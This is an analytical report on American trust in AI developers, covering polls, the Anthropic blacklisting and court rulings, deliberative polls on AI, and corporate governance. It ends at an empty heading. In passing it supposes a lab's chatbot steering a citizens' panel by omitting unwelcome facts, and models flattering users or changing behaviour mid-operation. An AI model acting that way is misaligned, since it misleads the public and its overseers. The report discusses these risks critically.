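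| Source | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether they trust AI companies to make decisions about AI | 15 per cent do |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Their confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59 per cent have little or none |
| Gallup | Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27 per cent have "a lot" or "some" |
| Laughlin, May poll | Whether they can trust AI companies to use AI responsibly | "No" leads "yes" by 14 points |
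| Laughlin, brand tracking | Whether they trust a named AI brand to do the right thing | Trust leads distrust by 8.5 points, on average across ten brands |

These results can all be true at once. A person might trust a company to use a technology responsibly but not to make the decisions about it, which is a much greater power. The 15 per cent figure does not mean that 85 per cent distrust AI companies, because the total includes people who skipped the question or answered "don't know". Gallup's "businesses" could include a bank with a chatbot. Morning Consult's 14-point gap would be the same whether 30 per cent said yes and 44 per cent said no, or 40 per cent said yes and 54 per cent said no.

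The polls also ran at different times. YouGov finished in December and Pew a few days before the government blacklisted Anthropic, while the Morning Consult poll came ten weeks after the blacklisting. Because each pollster asked a different question, differences between their figures cannot show a change in opinion. Only repeated questions can, and Pew and Gallup each repeated one. Pew's figure was the same as in 2024, 59 per cent, and Gallup's fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27.

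The widest gap is between Morning Consult's two results. On average, 58 per cent of people had no opinion of the brands it tracks, so the positive score reflects the views of a minority, some of whom use the products. The brands include Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and people knew both companies long before these products existed. Someone who uses Gemini every day may trust it and still answer "no" about AI companies in general.

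Morning Consult also asked people which statements about AI companies they agreed with, including a few about intent. Thirteen per cent agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products could do, and 12 per cent that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. Thirty-one per cent agreed that the companies put profit before the public good, and 28 per cent that untrustworthy people run them. More people doubted the companies' motives than believed in them, but most endorsed neither view. The companies did better on ability, with 30 per cent agreeing that they were helping to advance medical and scientific research.

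### Party, income and use

Opinions of AI companies divide along party lines more than they used to. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats lacked confidence in the companies. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found, the figures were 53 and 65 per cent. The share lacking confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI moved the same way, falling from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rising from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. The White House changed hands between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the administration, or the companies' closeness to it, as much as the companies' conduct.

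Trust also varied with income in the May poll. People who earned $100,000 or more trusted AI companies by a net 11 points, while those who earned less than $50,000 distrusted them by a net 22. Anthropic found that the 6 per cent of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were more trusting of every institution in its survey, including AI companies. Using AI may build trust, or trusting people may be more willing to try new products.

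In Pew's survey, 44 per cent of adults said they had used ChatGPT, but only 8 per cent had used xAI's Grok and 6 per cent Anthropic's Claude. People's opinions of these smaller developers therefore usually come from what they have heard rather than from using their products.

### What people say when they answer aloud

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) shows some of the reasons behind those opinions. Between 23 March and 3 April, 1,087 US adults spoke their responses to open questions into a microphone, and the firm transcribed and sorted the answers. This let people give reasons that no pollster had thought to list. But the sorting depended on the firm's judgment, and the firm published percentages for only some of the answers.

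Slingshot asked people whether they had strong feelings about any of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. Most had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions mainly talked about ethical conduct, data privacy and surveillance, and whether a company put profit before the public good. Slingshot does not list ownership, boards or audits among the main themes. xAI and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, drew the most negative comments.

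Views of Grok depended less on the product than on what people already thought of Musk. The question encouraged this by telling people that Musk owned Grok and asking what they thought about that. But people also brought him up when asked about something else. When Slingshot described how Grok had produced and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 34 per cent responded with outrage or disgust, and many blamed Musk personally. Another 13 per cent had not heard of the incident.

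Slingshot also quoted Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI and asked whether people trusted him to manage them. Most did not, and several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the thing he warned about. A sizeable minority did trust him, citing his intelligence and track record, which are judgments of his ability rather than his motives.

### Anthropic's refusal and the blacklisting

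One event led some people to view Anthropic favourably. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

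In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which applies to companies essential to national security, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

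Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws, so two courts later ruled on the matter.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about them. The memo is poor evidence of what the contract contained, because he was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, who had less to gain than Amodei by taking Anthropic's side, filed a court brief in support of the company, according to the list of counsel in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic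 PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### The government's case and the company's

The government's main argument was about who should decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, posted that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Nobody elected Amodei, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has some power over national defence whether or not its motives are good. The department also said it wanted neither of the two uses. Its spokesman Sean Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department had no wish to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

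Its second argument was about risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

Anthropic replied that its restrictions were only written terms and that, once it had delivered a model, it could not see how the military used the model, change it or shut it down. Lin found no evidence to the contrary. Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right about the law, a promise to obey it would not have prevented that surveillance.

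The two sides' positions on surveillance seem close enough to settle. The department would have lost little by agreeing not to watch Americans en masse if it did not want to, and Anthropic might have gained little from the extra wording if the law already forbade it. They disagreed partly about who would interpret the limits. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at one meeting that the department could phone for permission to make an exception, which he took as a demand for a role in military decisions.

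### Was the refusal publicity?

Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote that Anthropic had exploited the talks for its own public relations. Some of Amodei's actions fit that description. In January he published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. He discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February, during the talks, and announced his refusal in a public statement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a reputation for principle could help it do so.

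Other facts are hard to explain as publicity. The two restrictions were in the military's terms before anyone argued about them. Hegseth had spelled out the punishment two days before Amodei refused, so the company knew that refusing could be very expensive. It later said the blacklisting had lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have been a much quieter way to part.

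A sincere company might still want people to know what it had given up, so the publicity does not count heavily against it. It matters more that few insincere companies would probably have refused under the same threat, since Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders would accept heavy losses over these two uses. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if a worrying safety test threatened to delay a profitable model, because the public might never find out about that decision.

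### Two courts on motive

By April, split interim rulings had kept Anthropic out of the department's contracts but let it work with other agencies. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it. One of her reasons was an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

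On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the other, broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that Anthropic probably acted "with noble intentions" but that the definition of a risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company might have no switch to turn Claude off, but it shapes every new version through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to cover deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

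Much of the difference between the rulings comes from differences between the two laws. But both courts also had to decide why the government had acted, and they disagreed. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions, while the appeals court found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. These judges had full briefing and still reached opposite conclusions about a motive, so disagreement among voters does not show that they were careless. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request.

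### How people took the story

Slingshot asked people about the dispute a few weeks after the blacklisting and found praise for Anthropic across party lines. Some people treated the blacklisting as proof that the company had done the right thing. A 27-year-old Democrat from Ohio said that "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal."

However, respondents had already read in the question that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the department had then blacklisted it and signed a deal with OpenAI instead. The question left out the department's statement that it wanted neither use and its argument about who should decide. It also omitted that Anthropic had accepted many other military uses, which might have surprised people who praised the company because they opposed AI in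 war. In the terms of the story model, people received a motive, an act and a punishment, with no competing account. They were then asked what they thought about AI in war, not about Anthropic, so nobody can tell how many would have praised the company unprompted.

Another question in the same study shows how much such details matter. Slingshot told people that the military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, half of them in the first 24 hours, and asked how they felt about it. Support was the most common reaction, although the question about Anthropic had mostly drawn opposition to AI in warfare. A fairer test of the dispute would randomly assign people to read either Slingshot's version or one of the same length that included the department's reasons.

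### One episode and a reputation

The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America, seems to confirm that the refusal helped Anthropic. Axios reported that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Republicans rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, a gap that was only one point in 2024, but the two parties' ratings of Anthropic were one point apart. That is unusual for an AI company, and more so for one that the president had called "radical left".

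Morning Consult's tracking suggests a much smaller effect on the public as a whole. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in Anthropic rose by 1.4 points, while net trust in Gemini rose by six. In March and April, just after the president's attack, 73 per cent of Americans still had no opinion of Anthropic. The ranking may largely reflect the views of people who already knew the company, which would explain why the two results differ. There is no ranking from just before the dispute, so researchers cannot tell how much the dispute contributed to Anthropic's position.

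xAI's balance of trust fell by 5.5 points over the same year, the most of the ten brands, but 80 per cent of people had no opinion of it. The fall is what Slingshot's answers about Musk and the images would predict, though the tracking cannot separate the man from the scandal.

The evidence suggests that people distrust AI companies as a class, and that the minority with views on a particular firm often base them on its leader or a single episode. That can be sensible, since Musk controls xAI and Anthropic's refusal was expensive. But it is a mistake to extend those judgments to matters that the leader or episode reveals little about, such as whether Claude is safe or Grok is accurate.

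### What people want instead

People who distrust the companies mostly want outside control. In Anthropic's survey, 71 per cent said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans. Support was almost the same among the heaviest AI users (74 per cent), although they trusted the companies more. When asked to choose the three measures that would best ensure AI serves humanity, 47 per cent of respondents chose legal liability for harm, 44 per cent chose putting safety before growth, 29 per cent chose independent watchdogs with real power, and 27 per cent chose slowing development.

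Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports that more Americans thought federal rules on AI would not go far enough (41 per cent) than thought they would go too far (27 per cent). It cites an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, taken in spring 2025, in which 79 per cent agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. A company could satisfy such a rule with a label, but the label would not tell anyone how the company had tested its models or who could stop a release.

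People want regulation from a government they do not trust to regulate. In the AI Index's comparison, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country, against an average of 54 per cent. The preference may still be consistent, because someone who trusts neither companies nor officials can want each to restrain the other, and liability would give part of the job to courts. Independent experts ranked highest in Anthropic's survey, but the question did not say who would choose or pay them. People gave all these answers without hearing what each measure would cost, and their views may change after discussion.

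## What changes when people deliberate with balanced information?

People often answer ordinary surveys before they have heard the arguments. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public, gives its members balanced material and time to discuss it, and then surveys them again. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and, according to Colorado Politics (2026), ran the first such poll in the United Kingdom in 1994. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which he now directs, has used the method several times to ask people about AI.

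### How a deliberative poll works

Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a separate event in each country. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the procedure, which went as follows in the United States:

1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,082 adults, and 1,357 of them expressed interest in taking part.
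2. The organisers invited 968 of the interested people and kept the other 389 as a control group, who would answer the surveys without deliberating.
3. Participants received background material with arguments for and against 38 proposals, on matters such as whether chatbots should seem human. An advisory committee had vetted it.
4. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals in video groups of about ten. Stanford's software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members and intervened when people were uncivil.
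5. Each group agreed on questions for panels of competing experts.
6. The 393 people who took part answered a second survey, as did 238 members of the control group.

If support for a proposal rose by ten points among participants and three in the control group, deliberation would account for about seven.

That figure would still not show whether the reading or the discussion mattered more. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes a poll on the future of California in which the organisers used two control groups and gave only one of them the video briefing. Comparing the briefed group with the participants helps separate the effect of discussion from the effect of information.

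### More support for AI after discussion

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, ran a deliberative poll in Norway on three government uses of AI: choosing where refugees should settle, deciding whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and deciding which prisoners to parole. Their sample came from a random draw of 24,001 people, of whom 207 took part. The 118 deliberators met in June or September 2022, and the other 89 formed the control group. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the supplement to the study, gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

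| Use of AI | Deliberators, before and after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3, then 5.2 | 4.2, then 4.3 |
| Inviting people on sick leave to meetings | 4.3, then 5.2 | 4.0, then 4.1 |
| Deciding on parole | 3.6, then 4.5 | 3.5, then 3.4 |

Deliberation moved the average opinion of AI in parole decisions from mild opposition to mild support. Participants also said they knew more about AI afterwards. However, the experiment tested the whole event rather than knowledge alone, so it cannot show that knowledge caused the shift. Meeting friendly experts might have had the same effect.

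Meta's forums had similar results. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, and in every one more people thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before. Among Americans the share rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in 2023 and from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent in 2025. Even after deliberating, the Americans in the 2025 forum were less positive than those in the 2023 forum had been beforehand.

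At Meta's November 2025 forum on wearable AI, such as glasses with a built-in assistant, participants learned more about terminology than about how the technology works. The share of the 319 American participants who could identify a description of frontier AI rose from 51 to 79 per cent, but the share who could say what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12 to 13 per cent. A weekend of deliberation may therefore help people follow an argument about AI without enabling them to check a developer's technical claims.

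### Products and rules, but not motives

The published topics of these events concern products, rules and government services. None concerns whether a developer is sincere.

The wearables forum came closest by asking who should decide how people may use AI glasses. These are the percentages who supported each answer for public places:

| Who should decide | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People themselves, following social norms | 59.2 | 67.9 |
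| Governments | 31.6 | 38.9 |
| Companies | 22.7 | 23.9 |
| Nobody, because there should be no rules | 35.8 | 24.3 |

Support for governments rose by seven points, but the share with no opinion on that question fell by about as much, and the average rating hardly changed. Only the fall in support for having no rules was too large to put down to chance. In the discussions, participants doubted the government's motives as well as its competence.

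In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discuss proposals from Colorado's AI law, with control groups of 273 and 67 (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The law covers algorithms that make predictions for decisions about people, in areas such as work, health care and housing. Participants considered consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that build and use such systems. Those responsibilities are structural evidence about the companies, but participants were judging what the law should require of any company, whatever its reputation.

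In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess.

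A balanced briefing about motive would be hard to write. An advisory committee can check whether the arguments for and against a safeguard are accurate and complete. For a briefing on whether a chief executive is honest, the committee would have to decide how much space to give an old text message or a former colleague's complaint, and that choice could determine the outcome.

### Who paid and who chose the questions

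Companies commissioned or helped organise much of this work. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024) reviewed projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Meta organised its forums with Stanford and chose the four countries for the 2023 event, all of which had many Meta users. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the Industry-Wide Forum. The Norwegian experiment is an exception, since fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* names the Research Council of Norway as its funder.

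Stanford also has an interest, because "Deliberative Polling" is a registered trademark of Fishkin's and fees from it support his lab. He and Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, also helped write up the Norwegian experiment. Most of the evidence about deliberation and AI comes from people who believe in the method, though this is no reason to doubt the figures.

Outside groups vetted the briefing for the Industry-Wide Forum, including the digital rights campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions. Vetting can make the answers fairer, but the organisers still choose the questions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both assume that companies will sell agents. A sceptic might first have asked whether anyone should sell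 them before outside testers have approved them.

The sponsors welcomed the results. Cohere's chief AI officer said they underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which the company already focused on. In its account, Meta lists the findings and recommends more consultation, but names no product that it changed or promised to change. Paying for a deliberation is therefore weak evidence of good intent, as is a gift to safety research. A company would give better evidence by agreeing beforehand to follow the result or explain publicly why it had not.

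### What discussion does inside a jury

Jurors also deliberate, but they have to agree on a verdict. Researchers distinguish evidence-driven deliberation, in which jurors review the evidence together before they commit themselves, from verdict-driven deliberation, in which they vote early and then argue for their sides. The Los Angeles juror who said his jury went through every witness's evidence in both directions was describing something like the evidence-driven style.

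Reardon (2008), in *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, did not find a simple advantage for evidence-driven deliberation, in which jurors go through the evidence first. Mock jurors watched a trial on video, deliberated for about thirty minutes in either an evidence-driven or a verdict-driven style, and wrote accounts of what had happened. Among students, verdict-driven deliberation produced more consistent stories for the prosecution when the prosecution had presented its evidence in story order, and evidence-driven deliberation did so when the defence had. Among community members, the results were reversed.

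A pattern this complicated may not replicate, but it suggests that evidence-driven discussion will not reliably cancel the advantage of a well-told story, and that students are a poor guide to how other jurors deliberate.

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect called group polarisation. If most members of a panel begin by distrusting a developer, they will hear more arguments for distrust than against it, and members who disagree may not want to stand out. The panel could then end up more distrustful than its average member was at the start, without learning anything new about the company.

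The wearables forum shows a pattern of this sort. Participants rated proposals about when AI glasses should record and who should decide how people use them. Twelve average ratings changed by more than chance would easily explain, and ten of those moved further in the direction participants already leaned. For example, opposition to letting the glasses decide when to record rose from 55 to 73 per cent. But the same pattern would appear if participants had found good reasons for their first opinions.

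Both exceptions concerned companies. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support for letting companies decide how people use the glasses at work or school rose from 3.6 to 4.2. Support for letting them decide this for public places, in a future where many people wear the glasses, rose from 2.6 to 3.0. Most participants still opposed both ideas, so an event that Meta organised had softened distrust of companies only a little.

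Polarisation can also mean a widening gap between opposing camps, and deliberative polls seem to narrow that gap. In four American polls between 2019 and 2023, the average difference between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on the same scale. Both kinds of change can happen at once. For example, two parties that dislike a proposal can come to dislike it more while also agreeing more closely.

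The design of a deliberative poll probably helps. The organisers mix people at random, the material includes arguments a group might not think of, and members don't have to agree before answering the second survey. A jury is partly mixed at random, and lawyers supply something like the material, but jurors have to reach a verdict together.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) studies the small groups, of 5 to 12 members each, in Stanford's online deliberations. Groups tended to shift towards positions that members had supported aloud, especially when the speakers justified them well. Whether an argument was new to the discussion made no such difference. The influence of well-justified arguments could favour practised speakers, since, as Goldman warned, fluency can come from coaching.

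### Talking to an AI model instead

Deliberative polls are expensive, and many people now discuss politics with a chatbot. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared the two in *DeliberationBench*. They took 65 proposals from the four American polls and recorded how far deliberation had moved opinion on each. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and surveyed them about some of the same proposals before and after a conversation with an AI model. The six models used came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three-quarters of participants discussed their proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

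The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the model had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move towards the same proposals as in the deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so chatbot use alone does not explain the result.

The conversations barely changed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Opinions became slightly more spread out, though chance could explain the difference from the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that people did not move closer together because models may tell users what they want to hear more than a stranger with opposing views would, but they did not test that explanation.

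The six models changed people's views about equally, even though participants liked some far more than others. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures, but it was about as influential. A user's impression of a model is therefore a poor guide to how much the model is changing their mind.

The comparison has a weakness that matters for judging AI companies. Meta's 2023 forum supplied 34 of the 65 proposals, and Meta's Llama was one of the models. If the forum's framing favoured the industry, a model with the same bias would score well. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no briefing is free of bias. They also warn that a model deserves particular suspicion if its influence differs from a deliberative poll's in a way that benefits the model's maker.

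### When the company under judgment supplies the briefing

Larkfield, the fictional AI lab, could offer its chatbot to a citizens' panel deciding whether the lab needs an outside regulator. The chatbot might answer every question truthfully but mention Larkfield's safety research more readily than the fact that nobody outside the company has to approve a release. Panel members could catch a false statement by checking it, but they would have no reason to look for a fact they had never heard of.

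The six models in DeliberationBench had nearly identical influence, but this gives little reassurance that a model would treat its own maker impartially. The proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design. None concerned the conduct of a particular developer, the subject on which a model's maker would gain most from a biased answer.

Organisers can limit the danger by restricting chatbots to vetted briefing material, as Stanford did at the wearables forum, where 56.5 per cent of participants used the chatbot. A restricted chatbot can still stress one side of the material, but the committee at least knows what the material contains. Even with Stanford's own software, 20 per cent of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

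AI can also distort what a panel reports. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, points out that summarising tools tend to lose uncommon views. If 200 of 10,000 comments raise the same concern about one neighbourhood, a summary may fold them into a general category or leave them out. Weinberg also notes that a few AI laboratories and civic technology firms control most of these tools, and that there is no established standard for certifying them.

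Others think the companies' reach is too useful to refuse. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global public consultation through the main AI platforms, because no government or broadcaster can reach as many people as quickly. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. The proposal makes most sense for questions on which the platforms' owners have no common interest. They share an interest in how strictly governments regulate AI, so using several companies' platforms would not remove the bias on that question.

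### Small samples, stale opinions and weak influence

Critics object that a few hundred volunteers cannot speak for a country. Only 52 Coloradans took part in the October 2025 deliberation, so a result of 50 per cent could be off by about 14 points in either direction through chance alone. With 202 people, the margin is about 7 points.

Volunteers may also differ from everyone else. In Norway, 61 per cent of participants had higher education, compared with 37 per cent of the people drawn. Arnesen and colleagues reweighted their results by age, gender and county and found almost no change, but they did not adjust for education. The sample did closely match the population in gender, income and place of birth, and young people and immigrants, who often vote less, were well represented. The control group shows that the change among participants was real, but it does not make them representative.

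Simulating citizens would be a cheap way to get a larger sample. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated citizens with the real panel in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 AI agents from the survey records of real respondents, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed. Debate also did not consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

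Another objection is that the effects of deliberation may fade once people return to their usual news and friends. The AI results come from surveys taken around the event, so they don't show whether the effects last. Fading matters a lot if the aim is to educate voters, but much less if a panel gives its advice while its members are well informed. That advice can still go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out subjects such as immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect AI to cause the same problem.

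The most serious complaint is that nobody has to act on the results. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reported that, after the October 2025 deliberation, a working group that included the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce agreed on a replacement for the state's AI law. Under the proposal, a company that used an automated system to turn someone down for a job or a loan would have to explain the decision within 30 days. According to Government Technology, the company would also have to tell the applicant how to request human review "if available". The working group may have taken the public's views into account, but it had a business representative and nobody representing the deliberators.

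KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) covers a citizens' assembly at which 40 Utah residents discussed AI policy in September 2026. The advice in its headline, "Learn from experts, not from lobbyists", may reflect a similar worry. This advice about whom legislators should listen to is closer to a judgment about motives than anything in Stanford's polls.

OpenAI called its grants for deliberation projects "complements rather than substitutes for regulation", according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes*. Siu, who helps to run the forums, goes further in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025). She argues that competition and blind spots lead even well-intentioned companies astray, that voluntary experiments are not enough, and that policymakers should build public deliberation into how they govern technology.

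In the South Korean poll, the panel favoured finishing the reactors, and the government resumed construction. The government had asked one question that it had the power to act on, whereas a company can praise its forum's advice without following it.

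## Can non-experts check an AI developer's promises against its structure and record?

Deliberation can help people follow an argument about AI, but to judge whether a company has kept its word, they need evidence about what it did and who can stop it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in the company's DNA from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Outsiders could not check that claim directly, but they could look up who elects the directors in the prospectus Anthropic had filed in October.

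Structural evidence usually deserves more weight than such statements, because a company can write a sentence more easily than it can fake a regulator's veto. However, some structures can be almost as easy to adopt as a slogan. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations, so that legal form does not help in choosing between them. In August 2026, Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reviewed what 1,002 of the largest US-based companies disclose about nine AI topics. It found that 498 disclosed nothing and 119 disclosed only that their board oversees AI. A reader learns little from that last disclosure, because almost any board could make it.

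Structure also matters when the person in charge is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies police themselves even if Amodei's concern is genuine, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about testing, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for published evidence that the companies were keeping them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts, and searched the documents each company released by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

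OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent) and Anthropic met 24 (80 per cent). Google scored 77 per cent and Microsoft 73 per cent. Apple, the last to sign, met only four (13 per cent). The average was 53 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, scored at 0 in one place and 100 in another, and a reader could find the mistake with simple arithmetic. The next weakest commitment was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell the models.

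These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to explain how. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. Companies that made no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio.

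Wang and colleagues blame much of the difficulty on vague wording, since the White House never defined what "protecting children" required. Their two scorers agreed on 75.6 per cent of the items, compared with about half expected by chance. Even researchers who had worked out criteria together disagreed on almost a quarter of the items, so a juror or voter will probably find some of these promises impossible to judge.

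The study ends in December 2024. Some states have since made part of this reporting mandatory, and companies have changed some of the policies that earned them points. A 2024 score therefore cannot show whether a company still promises the same things.

### Who held OpenAI to its structure

OpenAI's nonprofit control failed its first test in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman but could not keep him from returning. The second came in December 2024, when OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It said it needed far more capital than its founders had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

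When OpenAI restructured that October, Delaware's attorney general attached conditions, including that the safety committee chaired by Kolter stay with the nonprofit and have the power to halt a model's release. So the nonprofit kept its control partly because state officials had legal authority over it as a charity. A non-expert can learn this from public announcements without deciding whether Altman is trustworthy, but the announcements don't show whether the committee would stop a profitable release.

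### Anthropic's trust

Before the share sale, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had less power over the company's board than its right to elect most of the directors suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board at that time. The trust elected four of the seven directors, ordinary shareholders elected two (chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela), and investors with preferred shares elected one. But one of the trust's seats was empty, so its directors held three of the six filled seats, and Amodei broke ties. He would have won a vote even if all the trust's directors had opposed him, as long as the other directors sided with him.

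The share sale gave the founders more power. Under the terms in the October filing, the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, while the trust still elects most of the board (Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026)). This could protect long-term research from shareholders who want quick profits. But the main protection against those shareholders is then the founders' own judgment, so anyone assessing the structure still has to judge the founders' character, which the structure seemed to make unnecessary.

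Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trust's agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot read the terms on which shareholders might dissolve it. These accounts also don't describe any decision where the trustees and founders clashed, so readers have no track record to judge it by.

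### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

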